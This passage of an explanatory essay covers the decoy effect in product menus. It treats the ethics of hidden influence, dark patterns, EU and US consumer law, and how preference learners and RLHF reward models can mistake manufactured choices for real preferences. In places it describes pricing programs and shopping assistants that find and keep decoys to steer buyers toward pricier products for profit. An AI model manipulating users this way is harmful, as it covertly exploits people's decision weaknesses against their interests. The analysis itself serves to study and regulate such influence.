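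A decoy can also take an option away. On a page with room for three products, D occupies a place that could have gone to blender C, which is as good as B, and anyone who would have liked C best never sees it. This objection doesn't apply when the page has plenty of room, so the difficult case is a decoy that is added without displacing anything.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator steers people's decisions covertly, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, whereas a persuader gives them reasons openly and a coercer leaves them no acceptable alternative.

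Buyers can see blender D but not the store's reason for listing it, and they may not notice that it has affected them. Those two facts alone can't make the listing manipulative, because stores rarely explain why they stock something and shoppers rarely know everything that influences them. Whether the store is manipulating buyers therefore depends mostly on whether D exploits a weakness.

Whether a decoy manipulates a buyer depends on why it works. If she treats "B is better than D" as a reason to prefer B to A, she makes a mistake, because D's motor has no bearing on whether B is worth $40 more than A. The store profits from that mistake. If she instead uses the menu to learn what a strong motor usually costs, she is reasoning sensibly, and the store has at worst misled her. Other buyers can hardly choose between A and B, and neither choice would be a mistake. D breaks the tie for them,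 but unlike a coin toss, it always favors the more expensive blender.

An influence can also exploit a weakness without being hidden. Suppose the store put up a sign saying that it stocks D to make B look better. Buyers who had been learning about prices from D would stop. Buyers who had only been comparing the blenders might still be drawn to B, just as two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. In the Princeton bookstore, a warning and "Sponsored" labels left most of the chatbot's influence intact. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) conclude in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. It would fail for a decoy that still worked with a sign beside it.

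Telling people more about the products is different from telling them why the store lists those products. A note saying that blender B costs the same as D and has a better motor would be true and useful, but it would probably also sell more of B by making D's inferiority easier to notice. Rules that require clearer product information would therefore do little against decoys and might make them more effective.

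### Intent without a planner

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases the reward it receives in training. A program that the store rewards for profit therefore has an incentive to list D if B earns more than A. Carroll and colleagues note that a system won't necessarily act on an incentive. For example, a program that scores each product by its own sales might never detect that listing D raises profit.

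They define intent without assuming that a system thinks like a person. A system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. Franklin and colleagues use this definition to separate incidental manipulation, such as manipulation that occurs by chance, from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome.

Buyers would see the same page whether a designer planned the decoy or a program found it. One way to tell a systematic decoy from an accidental one is to ask what would happen to D if it stopped helping B. The table applies when the store has another use for the space.

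| How D got onto the page | What led to its selection | If D stopped helping B |
|---|---|---|
| A designer had read about decoys | She expected it to sell more of blender B | She would replace it |
| A program used a model of how products affect each other | It calculated that D would raise B's share | It would drop D once the model had new data |
| A program tried many menus | Menus with D had earned the most | It would drop D if it kept testing |
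| The store lists every blender it can get | Nothing to do with B | D would stay |

The program that tries many menus is the hard case. It compares the results of its actions, which is a very minimal form of planning, but it may contain no information about why people switch to B. D is still on the page because of its effect on them, in the same sense that a moth has spots on its wings because they frighten birds, although no moth planned them.

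A program can't take responsibility for a decoy, so someone has to decide who should. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, based on its designers, the product's purpose, its user or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent, and it seems to fit decoys best. The decoy effect is well known, so a designer who lets a program add any product to a menu and rewards it only for profit should expect that the program might find a decoy. It is harder to blame the owner of the ice cream shop whose program changes one price by a few cents at a time. But if the owner later sees that nobody buys two scoops and that profit falls whenever two scoops get cheaper, and he leaves the price alone, he has adopted the decoy.

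Harm is difficult to establish for something as cheap as a blender. If D moves 3.6 percent of a million buyers from A to B, 36,000 people each spend another $40, or $1.44 million altogether. They also get better blenders, and many must have been close to choosing B already. Some may lose a few dollars' worth of satisfaction and others may gain, but as with the choice models, we can't tell which from sales figures.

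### Offered to be bought, or to be rejected

D seems objectionable partly because the store put it there for people to turn down. An expensive model that sells is different, even if it also makes the middle one look moderate. When Simonson and Tversky added the $469.99 Minolta, 21 percent of people chose it, so a shop would have had good reason to stock it regardless of how it affected sales of the other two cameras.

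A seller's profits allow a more exact comparison. In the earlier worked example, listing D raised the store's average profit per buyer by 0.23 if D had no effect on the other blenders, and by 4.05 if it had a pull of 0.8 on B. D's effect on the choice between A and B therefore accounts for 94 percent of the larger gain. With the much weaker pull that matches the experiment with stars, the figure is still about three-quarters. If the space on the page is worth 0.50 per buyer to the store, D is worth listing only as a decoy.

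This calculation doesn't require guessing the store's motives, and it treats a decoy the same whether a program found it or a person planned it. It does require a good estimate of D's effect, which the store can get from an experiment but an outsider usually can't. Many products will also be partly decoys and partly genuine offers. A restaurant might list a $300 bottle of wine partly because it makes the $60 bottle look reasonable, but still be glad to sell the $300 bottle.

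### Three defenses of decoys

A store might say that D helps buyers by giving them a better idea of the market. This is a good defense if D is typical of what other stores sell. But if the store chose D because it is unusually poor for $100, buyers who treat it as typical will conclude that strong motors cost more than they do, even though every price on the menu is real. The defense also doesn't apply to decoys that work without teaching people anything about a market, as when the options are sums of money.

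The store might also defend D as a real offer that anyone can accept, but the people who accept it pay the same as they would for B and get less. Careless customers could easily do this, like the survey respondents who picked *The Economist*'s print-only subscription. A phantom decoy avoids this loss because nobody can buy it, but the store can't defend it as a real offer.

The most appealing defense of decoys is that they can help people choose what is good for them. Suppose a cafeteria sells a burger and a large salad for $7 each. It adds a small salad, also for $7, and more people choose the large one. The behavioral economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called features of this kind *nudges*, which influence people without forcing them. Jesse and Jannach explain that a nudge in the original sense has to help people make better decisions, so an airline website that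 steers people toward extras they don't need doesn't qualify.

The small salad influences people in the same way as blender D. If hidden influence is wrong in itself, using the salad is wrong despite the health benefit, but if only harm matters, it may be acceptable. A middle position is to allow such influence when people consent to it. Someone who has asked an app to help her eat less sugar has chosen the goal and could agree in advance to decoys that serve it, whereas people in a cafeteria line haven't agreed to the goal or the decoys.

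Whoever arranges the options also has to decide what is good for the people choosing. Jesse and Jannach imagine a recipe recommender that has learned a user likes unhealthy food but highlights something healthier. They also say it isn't always clear whether products marked "Amazon's Choice" are the best ones for the customer. A store can easily believe that its customers need a better product when it profits from selling them one.

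### Decoys among dark patterns

*Dark patterns* are interfaces designed to push people into choices they wouldn't have made freely. According to Melamorsicata's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 and set up a website to catalog examples. One of his categories was price comparison prevention, in which a store makes it hard to compare two products. Gray and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, class this as a form of obstruction. A decoy does almost the reverse by making one comparison so easy that people may neglect the harder one, between the target and the competitor.

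Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, scanned about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 examples of dark patterns. They describe these patterns partly by whether the effect on users is covert, and they use a decoy as an example because shoppers may not realize that the extra option is there only to influence them. But decoys aren't among the 15 types of pattern they found. Their method relied on the text of web pages, which seldom reveals why a store is selling an inferior product.

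The UK's Competition and Markets Authority names decoys more directly in its report *Online Choice Architecture* (2022), which lists them together with choice overload as one of the design practices that can harm consumers or competition. The two have little in common psychologically, but a seller creates both by adding options.

Other dark patterns can change behavior much more than decoys do. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a dubious data protection plan. On a neutral screen, 11 percent accepted it, compared with 26 percent under mild dark patterns and 42 percent under aggressive ones that made declining slow and tiresome. Of the two versions, only the aggressive one made people angry. The study didn't test decoys, and its decisions were very different from those at Duke, but the increases of 15 and 31 percentage points are well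 above the average gain of 7 points from decoys there.

According to Melamorsicata, highlighting a recommended plan is ordinary design, but a pattern becomes dark when a company profits from agreement that people wouldn't have given if they had been informed and free from pressure. Blender D is a difficult case for this definition too, since the store's customers know all the facts and nobody is rushing them.

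### European law in December 2026

The main European law on selling to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each EU country has written into its own law. National courts and consumer authorities have used it against dark patterns. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it both falls short of *professional diligence*, the care and honesty that people can reasonably expect from a trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior.

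The size of the decoy effect makes the second condition hard to apply, because the directive doesn't set a percentage of consumers who must be affected. If a decoy moves 7 buyers in 100, the other 93 choose as they would have anyway, and a store could argue that the average consumer is one of the 93. A consumer authority could answer that the 7 made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that the store listed D for that reason.

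In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered customers a personal loan and unrelated insurance at the same time. The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But it held that offering the two products together isn't always unfair, so an authority has to show that a bias was likely to distort decisions materially in the particular case. By that standard, laboratory studies of beer and rectangles wouldn't be enough to show that offering blender D is unfair. The best evidence would be the store's own experiments, which it has already run if its program found D by testing menus.

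A trader can also break the directive by misleading people with accurate information. Suppose the store set D's price at $100 only to make B look like a bargain. Buyers who take $100 as the normal price for a motor like D's would be misled, even though D really does cost $100. This may be the best legal argument against a decoy, but it assumes that buyers learn from the menu, and the store would rely on the same assumption in its own defense.

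The directive's list of banned practices is relevant to phantom decoys. It bars traders from advertising a product at a given price while hiding good reasons to think they can't supply it, and from advertising one product and then refusing to take orders for it in order to sell another. A store that shows a blender as available when it has none is taking a legal risk. If it marks the blender as out of stock from the start, it is at least being honest about availability.

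Article 25 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but it normally wouldn't cover decoys aimed at shoppers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. A store that sells only its own blenders isn't a platform, and although a marketplace is, a decoy aimed at its shoppers is a commercial practice, which the directive would normally cover.

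Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* also lists Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act among the EU rules that bear on dark patterns. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behavior and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Overspending by $40 on a blender is hardly significant harm, but a decoy on a menu of loans or pension plans could cause more serious harm.

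The same provision covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so a company can't escape it just by showing that nobody wanted the distortion. But a technique that is neither subliminal nor deceptive must be "purposefully" manipulative to be covered. Franklin and colleagues proposed their account of intent to help interpret that word. A decoy that a program found and kept could qualify if a systematic pattern is enough, but probably not if a person has to have chosen the technique. According to the act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission likewise distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to judge for themselves. A store that hides its reason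 for listing D isn't open in this way, but a regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would cover both online and offline selling. It would repeal the 2005 directive, keep its substance and apply directly in all 27 EU countries. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behavior. Unlike Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the blender store.

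According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the new digital rules would count as unfair in itself. A consumer authority that showed that D manipulates people would therefore not have to show separately that the store fell short of professional diligence. The word "otherwise" makes it less clear whether the authority could also avoid proving material distortion. Much would depend on how courts interpret "manipulate". Existing EU laws describe dark patterns with various words, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert", and the law firm Goodwin (2025) says this has caused confusion. The choice of word could decide a case about decoys, because D does not coerce anyone and may not deceive them either.

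The proposal also lists practices that would be unfair in all circumstances. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, counts 62 of them, including ten dark patterns. Melamorsicata describes eight of the ten, among them false claims that stock is running out, preselected extras, fake notifications and buttons that shame people for refusing an offer. None of the eight is a decoy. CIOtrends also mentions designs that make a highlighted option seem like the only one, but a decoy works only if people can see the alternatives.

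Misleading price comparisons are closer to decoys. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) includes them in the list of dark patterns, while Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) places misleading reference prices in a separate list of misleading practices. The difference matters because the Commission could add to the list of dark patterns without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, object that this power wouldn't extend to practices outside digital markets. The Commission could therefore use it to ban decoys on a website's subscription page, but not in the same offer on a printed card.

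Personalized decoys would face further limits. Traders could not use profiling to aim advertising at people they know to be minors, or base it on sensitive data such as health records. Legal 500 reports that advertising in this sense includes product rankings and recommendations. A store that knew a customer was 15 could not use his profile to choose which blender to recommend as a decoy. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar rules on online platforms. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the corresponding article doesn't include one. If a system detected that an adult was wavering between two products and built a decoy for her, a regulator would have to rely on Article 10 or the general test.

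Article 26 covers software that can make purchases for people. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that it would apply to both retailers' own shopping assistants and independent ones. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the assistant would have to disclose this and ask the customer to confirm. According to CIOtrends, another law firm, Bristows, finds it unclear whether a commission paid after a sale counts as payment for proposing it, and whether a store's own assistant has a conflict of interest. Even where the rule applied, a customer would learn that the provider earns money when she buys B, but not why the assistant showed her D.

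None of this is law yet. On December 4, 2026, Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, and fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. Melamorsicata cites law firms that expect no practical effects before the end of 2028.

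### Rules in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury, so the extra $1.44 million that D brings in is large enough to consider. But an authority would have to show that customers lost this money rather than paid a fair price for better blenders. The store would also argue that anyone can avoid the injury by ignoring D, which is true of someone who knows how decoys work but less obviously true of someone who never notices the influence.

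The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, has concentrated on companies that trick people into paying or make it hard to stop. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it difficult to cancel. Unlike those customers, people who choose B know what they are buying.

Two older FTC guides deal with offers that are closer to decoys. One covers invented former prices, such as an inflated price that a store charges briefly so it can advertise a large reduction later. The other covers bait advertising, in which a seller advertises a product it doesn't want to sell so it can switch people to something else. Like a decoy, both tricks use one offer to sell another. But D has a real current price, and the store makes as much profit on it as on B. As long as the store would gladly sell D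 to anyone who asked, neither guide seems to cover it.

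## How can a preference learner tell an elicited choice from a manufactured one?

If a store lists blender D, its records will show that most customers chose the $100 blender B over the $60 blender A. Many recommenders and assistants are *preference learners*, systems that infer what a person wants from her choices. A preference learner trained on these records could conclude that the customers care about powerful motors and don't mind paying for them, and might start recommending expensive toasters to them too.

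An *elicited choice* stays the same across reasonable variations of the choice set, such as leaving out an option that hardly anyone wants. A *manufactured choice* depends on an option or arrangement that the system supplied. Both look the same in a sales record, which shows only what someone bought.

### One record, many explanations

In the earlier example, A's own value is 0.5 higher than B's, and D has a pull of 0.8 on B. *B's lead* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's share to A's, so it is zero when the two sell equally well. B's lead is −0.50 on a menu of A and B, and adding D raises it to +0.30. A learner that uses logit and sees only the three-option menu will conclude that people value B 0.30 more than A. After 10,000 sales, its estimate would be precise to within about 0.04 but would still have the wrong sign.

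A learner that allows for pulls has a different problem. With D on the menu,

B's lead = (B's own value − A's own value) + D's pull on B

If D is always there, the learner observes only the sum on the right. Each row of this table fits the store's records equally well.

| B's own value minus A's | D's pull on B | B's lead with D | B's lead if the store removes D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
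| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The store can find the right row by showing D to a random half of its customers. B's lead among customers who don't see D gives the difference in own values, and the change in B's lead when D is shown gives D's pull. With 1,000 buyers on each menu, the estimated pull would usually be within 0.18 of the true value.

The menus have to vary at random, or differences between shoppers can look like an effect of D, as with the travel site's hotels. If D has no pull but a recommender shows it only to keen cooks, who favor B by 0.30 while everyone else favors A by 0.50, the sales will look as if D had a pull of 0.80. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* shows that when menus depend on who is choosing, even people with perfectly stable preferences can produce arbitrary patterns of choice.

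A larger catalog needs a wider variety of menus. Menus of a single size are never enough to determine all the pulls, as an earlier section explained. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data on every possible menu of two different sizes is enough, provided that at least one of those sizes is neither two nor the whole catalog. For 20 products, every pair and every set of three would be enough, a total of 1,330 menus. A smaller collection can also be enough, depending only on which menus it contains, so a designer can check the plan before collecting any choices.

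All of this assumes that pulls add up. The neural network in *DeepHalo* (2026) doesn't need that assumption, but dropping it requires more varied menus. To learn whether D helps B less when blender C is also on the page, a store would have to show A and B alone, with C, with D, and with both. Each further option that might matter doubles the number of menus. The store also has to suspect D already. According to *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, analysts have often had to know which context effect they were looking for to find it in recorded choices.

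### What the person noticed

A learner can know exactly what was for sale and still be wrong about what a shopper considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shop with two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other costs less, has duller packaging and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

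Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where a person demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava. The learner knows which route she demonstrated but may be wrong about which others she could have chosen. *Regret* here is how much worse the learner's own route is than the one it would have taken if it had known her real options.

| What the learner assumes about her options | Did she really have the best one? | Average regret |
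|---|---|---|
| Fewer than she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than she had | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| More than she had | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

Each row covers 24 cases, and half or more of them did little or no harm. A few disasters, with regret as high as 24.7, raise the average in the last row. In one such case, the simulated person had only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner's model of her options left out the worse route and included several shorter, safer ones that she didn't have. It therefore inferred that she liked long routes and lava, when she disliked both.

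A shopping assistant could make the same mistake. If it shows someone only two overpriced blenders and she buys the cheaper one, a learner that assumes she chose from the whole catalog may infer that she likes high prices. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming that people had many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in their own peanut example, the learner assumes too many. A store can avoid guessing by recording which options it displayed. The simulations also used mostly random sets of options, so they show what can go wrong rather than how often it does.

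Shoppers may also overlook attributes. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that a person has one ranking based on every attribute, but compares two items using only the attributes that stand out. In their model, the probability that she picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)))

where w_k is the weight she gives attribute k, and the sum covers only the attributes that stand out for that pair. In one version, those are the attributes on which the two items differ most. Suppose a shopper cares equally about three features of a blender.

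| Blender | Power | Quietness | Durability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Y | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

Her full ranking is Y, Z, X. But if she looks only at the biggest difference in each pair, she will tend to pick X over Y for its power, Y over Z because it is quieter, and Z over X because it lasts longer. No fixed set of weights fits all three choices, so a learner can't explain them by modeling her as weighing everything. It can recover her ranking if it is given what stood out in each pair.

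Bower and Balzano cite a milder real example, in which people judged which of two legislative districts had a more compact shape. People chose district A over B every time, B over C 67 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time. If they had used the same standard throughout, they should have chosen A over C at least as often as they chose A over B.

A learner can recover all the weights only if, for each attribute, people notice a difference in at least one pair. If quietness never stands out, the learner can't find out how much people care about it, however much data it has. Bower and Balzano also assume that the learner already knows which attributes stand out, but a decoy may change which ones do. D costs the same as B, so the motor is the only difference between them, and a shopper who has just compared the two may still be thinking about motors when she considers A.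 A learner that overlooks this will treat her choice as evidence of how much she always cares about motors.

### Testing a suspicious choice

Removing D at random shows how it affects a group of shoppers but is a weak test of any one person's choice. Suppose the random part of each blender's value changes every time someone shops. Even if D had no pull, 23 percent of people would pick B with D on the menu and then A without it, compared with 35 percent if D had a pull of 0.8. A single switch is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when D works as when it doesn't. Removing D also doesn't erase what a shopper learned from seeing it, and she may repeat her earlier answer, as the Duke researchers suspected their students had done.

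The store could instead replace D with a decoy for the competitor, such as a $60 blender with a weaker motor than A's. If this decoy, E, pulled shoppers toward A as strongly as D pulls them toward B, B's lead would fall to −1.30 and its share to 21 percent. Averaging B's leads with D and with E (+0.30 and −1.30) gives −0.50, its lead with no decoy. A learner could then recover people's original leaning without showing them A and B alone, but only if the decoys were equally strong. If E's pull were just 0.2, the average would be −0.20. Someone who picks B even with E on the menu probably prefers B, but someone who switches to A may still have a real preference for B that is too mild to withstand the decoy.

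Letting people change their minds tests whether a decoy effect lasts. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) asked people to buy gasoline from offers that differed in price and quantity. The best offer had the lowest price per liter, which the screen didn't show. People had 20 seconds for each choice and could switch offers as often as they liked. They were paid according to the offer they had selected at a randomly chosen second, so they had a reason to pick something quickly and improve on it later.

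In the first experiment, with 111 participants, the target's share rose to about 25 percentage points above the competitor's in the first few seconds, then fell until the two were nearly level. In the second, with 198 people, nearly all non-students, the gap shrank to about a third of its peak. Some of the decline came from slower, more careful people making their first choice late, but most came from people revising a quick choice of the target. The researchers also removed the decoy or made it less obviously inferior in some trials of the first experiment, and switched it between the two main options in the second. The effect rose and fell in the same way.

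In the first experiment, however, the effect didn't fade when the target and competitor were equally good value. Someone who can hardly choose between A and B has no mistake to correct by revising her choice, and she is the kind of shopper a decoy moves most easily. The payment rule may also have exaggerated the early effect by rewarding quick, provisional choices. And the task had a right answer, whereas a shopper can't calculate whether a better motor is worth $40 to her. Gaudeul and Crosetto mention a proposal to treat the choices people don't want to revise as a practical guide to their welfare. A learner could give those choices more weight, although a shopper may also leave a choice unrevised because she doesn't think revising it is worth her time.

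Asking again later tests whether a choice is stable. Much of the recent evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favored the same answer 73.9 percent of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6 percent if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a learner should give slight preferences less weight.

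Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found larger swings in existing data. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person, 20 percent had ratings that differed by 15 points or more.

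A manufactured choice can be stable. If the decoy is on the menu both times, a shopper may pick the target both times because of it. A change of mind doesn't prove manipulation either, since her circumstances may have changed, for example if she bought a blender in the meantime.

Asking people for their reasons is the least reliable of these tests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants did not object to 91 percent of these swaps. One had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet.

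Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, and 40 percent showed some sign of awareness. The experiment shows that people can give a sensible reason for a choice they didn't make, though it doesn't show that their original choices meant nothing. A shopper who bought B because of D could likewise say she wanted a strong motor. Asking for reasons in advance may strengthen the decoy's effect, because Simonson's students tended to be more susceptible to decoys when they expected to justify their choices.

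### When there is no ranking to recover

A shopper may have no preference between A and B for D to distort, although these tests suggest that she does. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. John Payne, one of the Duke researchers, developed a similar account with James Bettman and others. As evidence, Ghafouri and colleagues cite *preference reversals*, in which people choose one option over another but rate the other higher. Someone who has never thought about what a better motor is worth may decide only when she sees the menu.

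On this view, the menu of A and B is just another context, and the figure of −0.50 describes what people do in that context. There is still a case for preferring that menu. Hardly anyone wants D, so shoppers lose almost nothing without it, and nobody added A or B to influence a choice between other options. But if D accurately shows what a strong motor usually costs, people who have seen it may choose better.

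A preference learner could treat a preference as a tendency across contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that if someone picks one answer over another in 75 percent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train a system on that as a weak preference. They distinguish this from cases where the person has no opinion or where her answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of presentation. But the percentage depends on who picks the contexts, so a store could raise B's percentage by showing D more often.

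*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposed a stricter rule for judging welfare from inconsistent choices. Bernheim describes the approach as defining welfare by what people choose rather than by their well-being or underlying goals. An analyst first decides which choice conditions are admissible. Roughly, x then ranks above y if, under those conditions, the person never chooses y when x is available.

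Suppose shoppers differ in their tastes but each one's tastes stay fixed. If both menus are admissible, the blender example divides shoppers as follows.

| Choice from A and B | Choice from A, B and D | Ranking | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A above B | 42% |
| B | B | B above A | 37% |
| A | B | None | 19% |

Most of the rest buy D. For the 19 percent whose choice D changes, the rule doesn't rank either blender above the other, so a learner that followed it would have no grounds for recommending either A or B to them. The learner would still rank D below both blenders for nearly everyone.

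Under fairly weak assumptions, the rule can't produce circular rankings. Take the shopper who picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If she picks Y when all three are on the menu, X no longer ranks above Y, because she chose Y when X was available. Y still ranks above Z, and Z above X. These two remaining rankings agree with her full ranking, though the rule leaves X and Y unranked.

The ranking depends on which conditions the analyst admits. Excluding the menu with D, because the store designed it to influence people, would rank A above B for the 19 percent. Excluding the menu without D, because shoppers knew less about the market, would rank B above A. Bernheim and Rangel present it as a strength that their rule never overrules a person's choices, and they acknowledge that it can't rank everything. Admitting more menus can only remove rankings. The rule also has trouble when a person's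 choices vary from day to day. If someone picks A nine times out of ten and B once from the same menu, the rule can't rank the two. A practical learner would have to tolerate some inconsistency, and its designer would also have to decide how much.

### A learner that chooses its own evidence

A learner that always shows D will never record the 19 percent switching their choice. If it treats its records as covering all conditions, it will infer a consistent preference for B over A in everyone who buys B. The problem gets worse when the learner's estimates determine which options it shows.

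Suppose a recommender adds D only when it estimates that people prefer B, because D is supposed to show what B's extra $40 buys. If its initial estimate favors B, it shows D and B leads by 0.30. If its initial estimate favors A, it leaves D out and A leads by 0.50. In both cases, the sales seem to confirm the initial estimate. Both versions could serve the same customers, and both would predict future sales accurately as long as their menus stayed the same. More data would make each version more confident in its estimate. If the version that favors B also stops showing A, no customer's choice can correct its estimate.

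*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* proposes using the menu that a person received as a clue to what she likes. This makes sense if, for instance, a travel agent who knows her put together a menu of hotels. If the learner picked the options, the menu reflects only what the learner already believed, and counting it as new evidence makes the learner more confident for no reason.

A decoy may also change what the person prefers. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a false record of their choice between two faces tended to favor the same face in later choices. In others, accepting a false record of their political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. If decoys work in a similar way, someone who bought B because of D may come to prefer B, and would then choose B in a later test without D, so the choice would look elicited. These experiments didn't involve decoys,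 so this is only a possibility, but because of it, a test is more informative before the learner has acted on its belief than afterward.

A learner can escape the first loop only if some menus don't depend on its beliefs. If 5 percent of 100,000 buyers saw one of the two menus at random, the learner could use those buyers to estimate D's pull to within about 0.11. It would have to exclude the other 95 percent from the estimate, because they saw whichever menu it expected to suit them.

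### Decoys in reward learning

In RLHF, people typically compare two answers at a time. Developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula linking scores to choices is logit with two options. A standard decoy cannot appear in a comparison of two answers, because it needs both a target and a competitor beside it. But a third answer can change which of the other two the system ranks higher.

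*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows in a simulation that adding a third option to the data can change which of two options RLHF produces. When the data covered only the two, RLHF almost always produced the one most people preferred. It almost always produced the less popular of the two once the third was included. A method based on majority votes produced the majority's favorite both times.

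A reward model can reverse a majority preference even when nobody changes their mind, as an invented example shows. Suppose 55 percent of people rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last, while the other 45 percent rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last. The brief answer beats the detailed one by 55 to 45. But if developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the brief answer wins 55 percent of its comparisons with the rambling one, while the detailed answer wins all of its comparisons with the rambling one. The detailed answer therefore wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons overall and the brief one wins 55 percent, so the reward model scores the detailed answer highest. The rambling answer works much like a decoy, because everyone ranks it below the detailed answer but only some people rank it below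 the brief one. Tests on individual choices would not detect this reversal, because it comes from how the reward model combines different people's preferences.

A learner's designers can also reduce errors by changing people's answers instead of the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports randomized experiments that tested this. The researchers taught participants a scoring rule for paths, then tried to make their comparisons fit a chosen preference model more closely. In one experiment, they displayed extra information about how each path scored. In another, they replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one that fit the model better. Such changes could help people express what they want more clearly, but the model would also appear more accurate if the changes merely taught people to answer in the expected way.

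The usual accuracy check may not reveal the difference. Wu trained reward models on data in which some human choices had been randomly reversed. Reversing 10 percent of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of choices were reversed for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. Errors did more damage in close calls. Reversing the closest 30 percent of comparisons changed 40 percent of the small model's preferences, while reversing the clearest 30 percent changed 23 percent. If decoys mostly sway people who are nearly indifferent, the errors they cause would be concentrated in these close comparisons.

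Features that nobody asked about can also influence a reward model. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly linked to people's ratings of chatbot answers was length, which the survey of their priorities hadn't covered. Weights from the first turn of a conversation correctly predicted only 54.8 percent of people's later choices between two answers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ratings alone can't show whether people really want longer answers or take length as a sign of effort, and some may do each.

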